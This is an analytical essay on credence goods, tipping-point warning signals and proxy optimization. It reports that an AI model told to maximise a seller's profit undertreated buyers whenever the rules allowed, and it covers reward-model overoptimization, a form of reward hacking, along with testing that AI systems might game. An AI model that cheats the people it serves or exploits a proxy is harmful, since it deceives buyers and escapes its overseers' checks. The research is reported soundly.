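Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as a coat, by inspecting it before they buy, but they have to use an *experience good*, such as a bottle of wine, before they can judge it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer can't reliably judge even after using it. Removing an appendix is an example, because the patient may recover just as well if the appendix was healthy. A bad result doesn't prove bad service either. *Credence Goods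 and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

The patient's problem persists because the surgeon, who has the information, may profit from hiding it. Delay, diffuseness and contestedness don't explain the problem, since the surgeon can see the appendix on the day, the operation affects one person, and nobody thinks that removing healthy organs is good care. Counterfactuality plays a small part, because the patient never learns how he would have felt without the operation, but a pathologist who examined the appendix could tell him whether it was diseased. An observer with all the data would know the answer, so by the earlier test this is a practical difficulty.

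### When lying pays

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses markets where the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Suppose Nina's boiler breaks down. A working boiler is worth £100 to her, and the fault is equally likely to be small or big. A small repair costs the engineer £20 and fixes only a small fault, while a big repair costs him £60 and fixes either. Only the engineer can tell which fault it is. He charges £40 for a small repair and £80 for a big one.

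| What the engineer does | Nina pays | His cost | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest small repair | £40 | £20 | £20 |
| Honest big repair | £80 | £60 | £20 |
| *Overtreatment*: a big repair for a small fault | £80 | £60 | £20 |
| *Undertreatment*: a small repair for a big fault, billed as big | £80 | £20 | £60 |
| *Overcharging*: a small repair for a small fault, billed as big | £80 | £20 | £60 |

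If nothing constrains him, the engineer makes the small repair every time and charges for a big one. Honest repairs would give the two of them an average gain of £60, but always making the small repair gives them only £30, because half the boilers stay broken. If Nina expects to pay £80 for an even chance of a working boiler, she won't call him, and neither of them gains anything.

*Liability* means the engineer has to leave Nina with a working boiler. This rules out undertreatment, but he can still bill every repair as a big one. Overcharging moves money from Nina to the engineer without wasting any, and competition limits how much he can take. If he charged £50 for every job, he would lose £10 on each big fault and make £30 on each small one, so he could still earn an average of £10 per job.

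*Verifiability* means that Nina can see which repair the engineer made, perhaps because he shows her the old part. This rules out overcharging, and whether he gains by lying then depends on his prices. If he charges £40 for the small repair and £80 for the big one, he earns £20 on either and has no reason to lie. If he charged £70 for the big repair, he would earn only £10 on it and would do better to make the small repair even when the fault was big. At £90 he would earn £30 on it and replace parts that only needed cleaning. In theory, competition keeps engineers honest, because customers can work this out from the price list and choose engineers who earn the same on both repairs.

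### What sellers do in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers for money. The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability was crucial, and verifiability had at best a minor effect.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) lists the results for markets in which sellers competed and were not liable. The last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

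| | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 53% | Impossible | 34% |
| Reputation and verifiability | 36% | Impossible | 46% |

Verifiability more than doubled the gains from trade in these markets, but theory had predicted that they would achieve all the possible gains. Dulleck and colleagues found that competition also helped less than expected. It lowered prices and raised trade to its maximum, but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

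Reputation on its own barely raised the gains, as standard theory predicts for a game with a known last round. A selfish seller cheats in the last round because he has nothing left to lose. Buyers expect this, so honesty in the round before earns him nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real tradesmen rarely know which job will be their last, and a bad reputation can put off customers they have never met. In a study of car repairs, Rasch and Waibel found that garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge.

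The amount of cheating also varies between experiments. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an online version in which Americans played each market once. Only about 30 per cent of sellers planned to cheat any of their four possible customers, and 66 per cent of buyers trusted a seller even without rules. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence about which rules help than about how many engineers cheat.

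### One patient and 180 dentists

To measure cheating in a real market, researchers need customers whose problem they already know. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one test patient to 180 Swiss dentists. He had a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity in one tooth. Under Swiss guidelines, according to The Journalist's Resource, dentists should leave such a cavity unfilled and check it again after a year. But 28 per cent of the dentists recommended treatment he didn't need.

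Some of the dentists may have sincerely disagreed with the guidelines, and a single patient can't show how dentists treat more serious problems. However, dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment, which suggests some were trying to fill empty appointments. In standard visits, the patient also got fewer such recommendations when he appeared to have higher social status. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference, so competition doesn't seem to have protected him.

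A second dentist might have given him better advice, but could have had the same motive as the first. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models buyers who get a second opinion from an expert who may also be dishonest. In the model, a dishonest expert exaggerates a minor problem only if he has time for the extra work. If 40 per cent of experts are dishonest and three-quarters of those have free appointments, 30 per cent of second opinions will also recommend unnecessary treatment.

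### A second opinion from a machine

An AI system has no appointments to fill, and asking it costs almost nothing. Nina could photograph the old part, describe the noise and ask whether the boiler needed a big repair. If this worked, it would turn many credence goods into goods that buyers can check.

The AI wouldn't have to be perfect to keep the engineer honest. Suppose he finds a small fault, and Nina will refuse to pay for a big repair if she catches him lying. He earns £20 by being honest, £60 by lying successfully and nothing if she catches him, so lying pays only if he gets away with it more than a third of the time. Checks that catch more than two-thirds of his lies are therefore enough, but that share includes lies to customers who never check. If only half of his customers ask an AI and he can't tell which ones, lying still pays, however good the AI is.

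The AI also needs evidence, which the expert often controls. A dentist takes the X-ray, and a mechanic decides what to photograph. Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs in which being able to diagnose the fault themselves didn't improve customers' outcomes, but online ratings did. Customers can see from ratings how a seller treated other people, whereas each buyer in the laboratory knew only how the seller had treated that buyer.

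In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on real patients in a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Overprescribing is well documented in Chinese hospitals, which earn much of their income from the drugs and services they sell. For a month in 2025, the researchers offered a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients who had booked online with certain doctors. Patients could discuss their symptoms with it before seeing the doctor, but they used it for only 17 per cent of visits.

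The offer still changed their treatment. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and the share that included diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. The researchers estimate that among patients who used the chatbot, prescriptions fell by 27 points and testing rose by 16. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and prescriptions fell most among doctors who had prescribed heavily before. The doctors did not change how they treated their other patients, so any protection from the chatbot was limited to the patients who used it.

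### Who checks the adviser?

The conversations in Sichuan show why a cheap second opinion may only move the problem. The chatbot added a warning 88 per cent of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but when it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the developers' legal risk. A company could face a lawsuit over a drug its chatbot recommended, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

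A disinterested doctor might also warn patients more about drugs than about blood tests, and the researchers acknowledge that the cautions protect patients as well as companies. They don't claim to know whether patients were better off. Total spending stayed about the same and patients' health showed no sign of worsening in the short term, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been for drugs that patients needed. The chatbot's advice is itself a credence good, because a patient who can't judge a doctor's advice can't easily judge the chatbot's either.

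The problem is more obvious when the AI works for the seller. Erlei had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the expert, with instructions to maximise the seller's profit. It gave buyers less treatment than they needed whenever the rules allowed. Without rules, 44 to 50 per cent of human buyers approached it, while 66 per cent approached human sellers. Under a liability rule, buyers trusted both about equally.

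In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal, such as maximising their own profit or the combined income of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, the share choosing a profit-maximising AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the market's income rose from 52 to 74 per cent of its maximum. Buyers still couldn't check the service, but they knew the seller's motive because the researcher guaranteed that the stated goals were true. In a real market, a company could claim that its AI puts customers first, and buyers would need someone to verify the claim.

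Giving buyers their own AI agents doesn't necessarily protect them. In simulations by Erlei and Meub, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted for both buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. The buyers' agents soon learned to look for low prices, but they didn't infer from the margins which repair a seller would prefer to make. When there were no rules, sellers' agents with no stated goal undertreated almost every buyer with a big problem. Verifiability, which had helped human buyers and sellers, reduced the gains these agents achieved from 47 to 9 per cent. Sellers' agents told to maximise combined income undertreated only 6 per cent of the time, but they set prices so low that they lost money. Newer models may reason better about prices. The simulations also tested bargaining rather than second opinions, since the buyers' agents had no way to inspect the fault.

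### Advisers with opposed interests

Asking several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two AI systems misses one lie in five. If their errors are independent, only one lie in 25 will get past both. But if they were trained on the same data, or their developers both fear lawsuits, they may miss the same lies, and consulting the second adds little.

Advisers with opposed interests are better still. If a chatbot recommends tests almost every time it mentions them, its recommendation is weak evidence that a patient needs one. Her insurer would have to pay for the test, so an AI adviser working for the insurer has a reason to advise against it. If that adviser also recommends the test, she has good evidence that she needs it. If the two disagree, she doesn't know which is right, but she knows to ask for an explanation and perhaps a human opinion.

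This works only if both advisers see the same evidence and have different interests. Two dentists with empty appointment books would both gain from filling the tooth, and so would an AI adviser's developer if it earned a commission on fillings. The patient also has to know what each adviser stands to gain. None of the experiments described here gave buyers two advisers with opposed interests, so it is unclear how well people would use them.

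Someone also has to check the advisers against known answers, as Gottschalk and colleagues did with the dentists. Sending a patient to 180 surgeries is slow and expensive, but a regulator could send an AI adviser thousands of invented cases in an afternoon and publish how often it recommended unnecessary treatment. Patients could then choose an adviser by its record, even if they couldn't judge any single answer. The regulator would have to vary the cases and make them look like ordinary requests, so that developers couldn't train their systems to behave well only during the test. It would also need cases on which independent experts agree, and these are easier to find for superficial cavities than for chronic back pain.

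## Goods that decline unseen and then collapse

Some goods can decline without anyone knowing, unlike the removal of a healthy appendix, which the surgeon knows about even if the patient never finds out. A bank may serve its customers normally for years while more and more of them become ready to withdraw their savings at the first bad news. The number of withdrawals stays ordinary until that news arrives and they all try to withdraw at once.

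The bank has lost *resilience*, the capacity to recover from shocks. It may also be close to a *tipping point*, where a small change in conditions suddenly shifts a system to a very different state. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* gives the example of a lake that turns from clear to murky, and notes that getting back to the earlier state is typically difficult.

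### Slower recovery under a steady average

Near many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. A simple equation shows how this could be visible in data:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Suppose that 60 per cent of a town's residents usually trust the council, and let x(t) be the difference from 60 in year t. The number a is the share of that difference that remains a year later, and the noise is each year's new random shock, with variance σ². In the long run the variance V of x is the same every year, so V = a²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − a²). The table compares a resilient town with a fragile one after a scandal that lowers trust to 52 per cent:

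| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one year after the scandal, without new shocks | 56% | 52.8% |
| Trust three years after | 59% | 54.2% |
| Variance of x | 1.33σ² | 5.26σ² |
| Correlation between one year and the next | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Average trust is 60 per cent in both towns, so an official who watches only the average will miss the difference. Someone who watches the fluctuations could notice them growing larger and lasting longer. Rising variance and rising *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive readings, are the two most common *early-warning signals*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) described growing evidence that such signals appear in many kinds of system, from ecosystems to financial markets. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* says researchers have since reported them in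 laboratory yeast and in patients before the onset of depression.

If the signals are reliable, they strengthen the hopeful side of the argument, because people could detect a hidden decline in data they already collect, without knowing its cause. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment on a whole lake that provides some of the best evidence. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The researchers caused the change themselves, so they knew the lake was approaching a tipping point.

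### Two crowds that differ by one person

Societies can have tipping points because people's decisions depend on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before he joins in. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still break a window, but nobody would join him.

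A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as violent and the second as peaceful, although they differ by one person. Chance alone can produce such differences. If a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, a random crowd of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody who would start a riot. Granovetter calculates that more than half of such crowds would produce at most one rioter. The same reasoning applies to strikes and bank runs.

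Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once it passed about 12.2.

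In this second example, the crowd takes longer to settle after a small disturbance as it nears the tipping point. Near the point where the riot stops growing, the slope of F plays the role of a in the earlier equation. With a standard deviation of 11.5, two or three people riot and the slope is about 0.5. At 12.2, five or six people riot and the slope is about 0.9. Only about three more people riot, but a small disturbance takes much longer to die out. An observer who tracked how far small disturbances spread could therefore get a warning. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, there would be nothing to track before the first window broke.

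Real people probably don't have such exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome depend less on who is in the crowd. Collective behaviour may therefore be more predictable than Granovetter's first example suggests.

### Opinions that people hide

Predicting a revolution this way requires knowing what people would do if others acted first, and people may have good reasons to hide that. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) calls this *preference falsification*, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of being dishonest. While the government looks strong, many of its opponents praise it because that is safer. If a minor event leads a few to speak out,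 opposition becomes a little safer for the next person, and support for the government can collapse.

In one of Kuran's examples, the opposition grows only if people expect more than half of the public to support it, and it then settles at 80 per cent. In another, after discontent has grown and opposition has become more rewarding, an expected 20 per cent is enough and everyone ends up joining. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible change minus the push needed to start it, so it rises from 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In both examples everyone publicly supports the government beforehand. A small protest can also die out as quickly in the second example as in the first, so critical slowing down might never appear.

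Some regimes have fallen unexpectedly. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and his monarchy fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lohmann reports in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) that half a million East Germans joined a revolt in 1953, which the regime crushed. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

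A sceptic could object that hidden discontent can explain any revolution after the fact. In his later essay *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, but other theories could predict that too. Surveys provide more direct evidence, though they don't all support his model. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp reports that East German protesters surveyed in 1990 had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Hope of success may have motivated them, whereas people in Kuran's model ignore their own influence on the outcome. But the protesters already knew they had won when they were surveyed, which may have affected their memories.

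Better surveys can reveal some hidden opinions, so the difficulty is partly practical. Researchers might give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus "I want a new government". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about half the population wants a new government, and nobody has had to admit it. But Kuran's model implies that discontent alone can't start a revolution, so an observer who knows how many people are unhappy still can't predict when they will act.

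### False alarms and missed collapses

Researchers often test early-warning signals on historical records of systems that collapsed, which can mislead them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions. Occasionally, bad luck alone pushed the population below the level from which it could recover. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before the 266 collapses they examined than in simulations chosen at random, even though no tipping point had been approaching.

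This happens because a population that dies out by chance must first have had an unusual run of losses. Each reading in that run is close to the one before and far from the normal level, which raises autocorrelation and variance. A researcher who looked only at the collapses would count these increases as successful warnings. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point, they got no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they don't claim this method is immune to the problem.

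*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports critical slowing down in 88.2 per cent of students before they dropped out. To use that finding, a school would need to know how often the signal also appears in students who stay. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 students will drop out and 44 of them show the signal. If 30 per cent of the other 950 show it too, the school will flag 329 students, of whom only about 13 per cent will drop out.

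Some collapses give no warning, as when a student leaves suddenly because her family moves to another town. In other cases, researchers may be watching the wrong quantity. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) explains that in a system with many dimensions, the slowing may not show up in the one that people measure. For example, trust in a town's council might recover from scandals as fast as ever while trust in its courts recovers more slowly. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even a real signal may not give people a warning they can act on, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports for honey bees.

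### Too few years of data

Social records are usually too short to show slowing down clearly. Suppose a country has measured trust every year for 30 years, and a was 0.5 in the first 15 years and 0.9 in the last 15. With n yearly readings, the standard error of an estimate of a is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), which is 0.22 for the first period and 0.11 for the second. The difference of 0.4 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so even this large loss of resilience could be due to chance. Weekly surveys would add less information than their number suggests, because if trust takes years to recover, they record the same few recoveries in more detail.

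When direct measurements cover only a short period, it can be hard to predict when a system will collapse. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth, has been measured continuously only since 2004. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen therefore used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a proxy. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method but allowed for uncertainty in the old temperature records and in the method's assumptions, and their estimates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

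Both sides take the risk of collapse seriously but argue about whether anyone can predict when it would happen. Trust surveys cover a much shorter period than the temperature record, and nobody has equations for trust comparable to those for ocean physics. Yearly democracy scores are no better suited to predicting a collapse, because the experts who produce them often disagree.

### What machine learning adds

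Machine learning might find patterns that simple statistics miss, but far too few collapses have been recorded to train a model on. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) explains the usual solution. If very different systems behave alike near a tipping point, developers can train a network on simulations and then apply it to real records. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network this way, and it detected approaching tipping points better than variance or autocorrelation did, both in simulations and in several real records.

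Other researchers have extended the idea. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar network reliably predicted real changes, from abrupt climate shifts to collapsing animal populations. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that change in separate steps, and its tests include an economic model. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) try to predict both whether and when a system will tip.

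These networks may give earlier warnings than critical slowing down, but they remain prone to false alarms, especially in cases unlike their training data, according to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026). This is a serious problem for predicting collapses in trust and institutions, because developers can simulate a lake fairly realistically but don't know which simulations resemble a society losing faith in its courts.

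Financial markets are a useful test because they produce abundant data on human behaviour. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested whether variance and autocorrelation in small investors' trades could predict sudden changes in how large institutions' trades moved prices. The indicators scored between 0.504 and 0.560, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study suggests that investors start copying one another too suddenly for warning signals to build up. A neural network might do better than these standard indicators, but a lack of data can't easily explain their failure.

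The closest thing to a success with institutions comes from archaeology. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* looked at yearly building activity in what is now the south-western United States and found critical slowing down before several upheavals. The researchers argue that such upheavals may happen when distrust of the old way of doing things spreads. This is suggestive, but building activity is only an indirect sign of trust, and the researchers already knew when the upheavals had occurred.

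None of this evidence shows that early-warning signals work for trust or institutions today, but there is some reason to keep looking. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* finds that adding people to models of an ecosystem can hide the ecosystem's usual warning signals, but that data on the people often give better warnings than data on the environment.

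A convincing test would follow hundreds of towns, most of which will never have a crisis. Researchers would publish their warnings in advance and count both false alarms and successes. They could state each warning as a probability, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends, so that a council could weigh the cost of acting against the risk of doing nothing. Comparing many towns would also make up for each town's short record, unless national scandals affected them all at once.

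The test would have to be run before anyone's pay depended on the results, because a council rewarded for steady trust scores could time its surveys to avoid scandals and look more resilient than it was.

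## How far optimization drifts under each difficulty

A council that times its surveys to avoid scandals improves its score and nothing else. Christiano feared that AI would bring about the same thing across a whole society. Applied to goods such as trust and autonomy, the argument has four premises:

1. People and machines put their effort where they can measure results.
2. Goods that nobody measures lose out when they compete with measured goods for the same resources.
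3. People can correct this only if they can see a gap between the measure and the good.
4. Some gaps stay invisible.

Each premise holds under some conditions and fails under others, so the size of the drift depends on the good.

### A teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of performance. They argue that a bonus makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from whatever earns no bonus. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't.

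Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth B₁ to the school and an extra hour on thinking is worth B₂. Each extra hour the teacher spends on basic skills takes k hours away from thinking. If the test is accurate, the best bonus for an hour of basic skills is

α = B₁ − kB₂

If basic skills were her only task, the school would pay her the full value of the hour. With two tasks, it should subtract the value of the teaching that the hour displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth £10 an hour and k is 0.5, the best bonus is £5. If teaching thinking is worth £30 an hour instead, the formula gives −£5. But a school can't sensibly fine teachers for good results, because they could easily lower the results to avoid the fine, so the best bonus is zero, even though the test is accurate and basic skills are worth having.

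The case for a fixed wage is strongest when the teacher can move her hours freely between the two tasks. Even a tiny bonus then leads her to spend every hour on basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the neglected task is essential, the employer should offer no bonus at all. Their proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as their employer asks.

The advice reverses when k is negative. Drilling vocabulary, for example, may make it easier to lead a discussion. If each extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to add half an hour on thinking, the best bonus rises to £15. Rewarding a measured good can therefore help an unmeasured one, so the second premise applies only where the two compete.

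The first premise has exceptions too, because employers often choose not to offer strong incentives where they could. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, franchise owners paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive to raise sales or profits. In their model, this is because a manager with a sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of the chain's property, whereas a franchise owner who neglects her restaurant bears the loss herself.

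Employers can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A school could have an AI tutor drill basic skills and pay its teachers a fixed wage to lead discussions, although drills and discussions would still compete for the pupils' time. Weak incentives are harder to apply to the tutor. A teacher on a fixed wage may still care whether her pupils can think, but training the tutor only on test scores gives it no tendency to teach anything else.

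### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximizes a proxy for what people value. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still give up a little of a missing attribute to get more of one in the proxy.

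Their example is a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the platform starts with the numbers in the first row:

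| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because the platform had been earning too little. After that the proxy keeps rising while the total value falls.

The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which it has no limit. First, any change to the world must become either impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, which can result from diminishing returns combined with rising costs. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the harm doesn't depend on which algorithm the designers use or which attributes they include, as long as they leave at least one out.

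The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that these conditions are both too restrictive and too weak. They exclude any case with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such cases too. They also don't show that anyone will end up worse off, because the missing attributes may reach their minimum before much is lost. A platform that started with a total of 12 would gain from the same optimization, ending at 14.1.

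Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best attainable state keeps some missing attribute above its minimum. Full optimization of the proxy then can't reach a best state, though it may still improve on the present. The stricter condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimization then leaves people worse off than they started. The platform meets this condition because the best possible feed with no diversity totals 17.3, compared with 18 at the start.

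Actual Balance is plausible for trust or autonomy, since few people would accept a society with the minimum of either in exchange for higher income. But as Neth points out, these results describe where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there. They also assume that the optimizer controls every attribute, whereas a platform can badly damage its users' friendships without being able to reduce them to the minimum.

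### Changing the proxy in time

In the platform example, designers who could see the total value would stop at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that correcting the proxy can work. Suppose people regularly revise it to include the attributes where a given amount of resources would currently add the most value. Each round then improves the world, provided that the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Whether correction works therefore depends on how fast the machine optimizes relative to how fast people react. A monthly review may be enough for a system that changes society slowly but not for one that changes it a hundred times faster.

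Neth replies that this method requires people to know how much each attribute matters at each moment. If they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. He considers a simpler rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm comes late, or if a natural disaster or a hostile group might have caused it instead. These two difficulties, delay and counterfactuality, are the main support for the fourth premise.

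### Experiments with reward models

AI researchers can study drift directly by choosing a "true" score themselves. A *reward model* is a program trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model's scores as the true scores, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies, then optimized answers against the proxies' scores.

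The true score rose at first and later fell. One of the methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. Let d measure how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones (technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The true score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000.

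These experiments are old and used models from the GPT-3 generation. Some of the results were reassuring. Proxies trained on more data drifted less, and in this test a more capable model didn't exploit the proxy more. With a language model five times as large optimized against the same proxy, the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and the true score was about the same.

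Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise does limited harm. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves. Each gain of one point in the proxy then brings an expected gain in the true score of

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

If the error varies as much as the true score, half of every gain in the proxy is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. In the experiments the true score began to fall, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as mistakes that the search could exploit.

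*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same rise and fall, fitted by a similar formula, in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Because chatbots can win approval by writing longer answers, the researchers tried correcting for length. This didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that correcting one obvious flaw doesn't necessarily remove the others.

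Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the best reason to expect mild drift. They study how much true improvement is possible with M comparisons between answers and a limit K on the divergence. Ignoring constants, the answer is

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, stronger optimization brings no further benefit without more comparisons. One theorem implies that, with well-chosen comparisons and a well-built proxy, the gain levels off instead of collapsing, however strong the optimization. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true score reached with each proxy grew roughly in line with the formula.

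However, the limit rises very slowly with more data. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises it by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, and have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a chatbot. More importantly, every comparison in their model depends on the true score, sometimes with noise, so the data leave out nothing that matters. That was not true of the platform whose designers never measured diversity or wellbeing. Mild drift is therefore most likely when a proxy measures the whole good imprecisely, and severe drift when it measures only part of the good.

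### The measurability gap

The experiments leave out an obstacle that matters in the wider economy, because a reward model can check any number of answers at almost no cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare how fast AI makes work cheaper to do with how fast it becomes cheaper to check. For each task they define two costs:

- The *cost to automate* is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves it.
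- The *cost to verify* is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result becomes clear, divided by her experience. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee a result before it arrives.

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 60 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 45, the gap is 15 percentage points. If AI learns to do 80 while people can still afford to check only 45, the gap grows to 35 points.

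Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power grows quickly and human time doesn't. Experts may also become scarcer. If AI does the routine work that beginners used to learn from, fewer of them will become experts, and existing experts may train their own replacements by recording what they know. An expert with twice the experience halves the effective wait, but checking costs 50 per cent more if she charges three times as much. Companies will still be tempted to use AI for work they can't check, since they keep the profits and others bear much of the risk.

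Better tools could narrow the gap by summarising what an AI system has done so that experts can check it quickly. People could also gain experience faster by practising on simulated cases. Catalini and colleagues add that developers can design systems to behave cautiously when oversight fails, which would limit the damage without making anything easier to check.

This is a theory, and nobody has measured the two shares. It probably understates how far AI could speed up checking. Under the paper's formula, a surrogate that reveals a result after 3 months instead of 24 cuts the cost to verify to an eighth. The gap can also be zero even when AI can do tasks that nobody can afford to check. If AI can do 50 tasks and people can afford to check 50, but only 30 tasks are on both lists, 20 of the tasks AI can do are too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues track that overlap separately.

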